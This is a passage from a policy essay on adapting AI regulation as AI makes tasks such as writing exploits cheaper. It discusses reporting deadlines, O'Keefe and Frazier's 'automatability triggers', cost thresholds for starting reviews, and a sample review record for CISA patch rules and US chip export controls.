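A late report does the most harm when someone else could have used the warning. If an agent has broken into one company's network, a report might let other companies block the same method. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's test took about 15 hours, so an attack like that could finish before either state's ordinary deadline. If a model has only given unsafe advice in a test, an accurate report in two weeks may be more useful than a hurried one in three days. A legislature could balance speed and accuracy by requiring a brief warning within a day and a full report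 later.

Agents could make reports quicker to write by searching logs and drafting the document. A deadline that lawmakers set because investigations are slow may therefore become longer than necessary. But agents can't speed up compliance with a mandatory waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, give the example of a rule that makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights. The length of such a period should depend on how long defenders need to prepare.

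### Starting a duty when AI can do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier's paper, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes "automatability triggers", under which a duty takes effect only after AI has made compliance cheap enough. The two generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they present the idea as a way to lower the cost of regulating too early.

Their example is an invented bill against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and would make it substantially easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, deciding whether a model meets that description takes experts, whom a small developer may be unable to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test:

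- wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of models that the bill doesn't cover
- misses no more than 1 percent of those it does
- is available to every affected company for at most $10,000 per model
- produces a summary that people can easily check.

The numbers are placeholders. Existing laws often exempt developers whose models used less than a set amount of computing. This spares small companies the expense but doesn't limit it for anyone else. An automatability trigger would cap the cost for every company and give software firms a reason to build the test.

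O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the duty could start too late if dangerous models arrive before the test does. Their trigger would also be hard to apply. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, the government would need to try it on about 300 of them without a miss, and only a handful may exist. The test's makers could use artificial examples, but then the Secretary would have to judge how closely these resemble real models.

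The trigger suits duties such as compiling records, where a delay does little harm, but it is a poor fit for patch deadlines. If CISA had waited until agencies could test and install every update automatically, attackers would have had longer to use good exploit-building agents.

### Starting a review when a task gets easier

When a rule depends on a task being difficult, a government could start a review once the cost, time or skill the task requires falls below a set level. The rule wouldn't change automatically, because the measurement could be wrong, and even an accurate one wouldn't determine whether the government should shorten a deadline, add a substitute control or drop the rule.

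The cost threshold that triggers a review has to leave time for the review. Suppose a patch deadline stops working when the cost of an exploit falls to $1,000, and a review takes six months. At Roodman and Bye's average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, costs fall 3.6-fold in six months, so the review should start when an exploit costs about $3,600. The threshold would be about $2,200 at their slowest rate, 4.7-fold a year, and about $8,700 at their fastest, 75-fold.

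Costs don't always fall gradually, though. Mythos Preview was the first model in Anthropic's study to complete any Windows exploit, so there was no earlier decline in cost to track. The review should therefore start on a set date if the measurement hasn't already triggered it.

When only a restricted model crosses the threshold, the government has some time before most attackers can do the task. AISI estimates that open-weight models may catch up in as little as four months, so a review that starts with a restricted model should finish within that time. The company that sells the model shouldn't be the only one to test it, because the company may want to advertise an ability or avoid a rule.

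### A review record

The four questions for finding the difficulty behind a rule supply the first entry in the record, and the other entries make sure that somebody checks it again. In these two examples, the thresholds and dates are suggestions that no agency has adopted:

| Entry | Letting agencies delay patches | US controls on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Few attackers can exploit an internal flaw that gives total control but isn't automatable | Chinese laboratories need at least a year to move the training of a leading model off Nvidia's chips |
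| Measure | Share of new flaws of this kind that an agent can exploit, and cost per success | Weeks, engineering hours and speed for a complete training run |
| Threshold | 10 percent, at under $4,000 each | One laboratory does it in under three months |
| Responsible body | CISA, using tests by a body that doesn't sell AI models | BIS, using evidence from outside engineers |
| Fallback | Treat these flaws as automatable, which gives agencies 60 days | Count only the limits on chips and chipmaking machines when judging the controls |
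| Next test date | March 2027, or 30 days after the release of a stronger model if that is sooner | June 2027, or when a laboratory announces such a run if that is sooner |

The assumption should be specific enough for a test to disprove. "Exploits are difficult" is too vague because it leaves out who finds them difficult and how much difficulty the rule needs. The fallback applies if the review finds that the assumption has failed, or if nobody finishes the review on time. Without a fallback, an agency could keep an outdated rule by doing nothing.

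CISA's review would be due now because Mythos Preview has already crossed the first threshold, exploiting 38 percent of the Windows flaws for about $2,000 each. The best-documented moves away from Nvidia's chips have involved inference rather than training, so BIS could wait until June unless a laboratory announces a large training run sooner.
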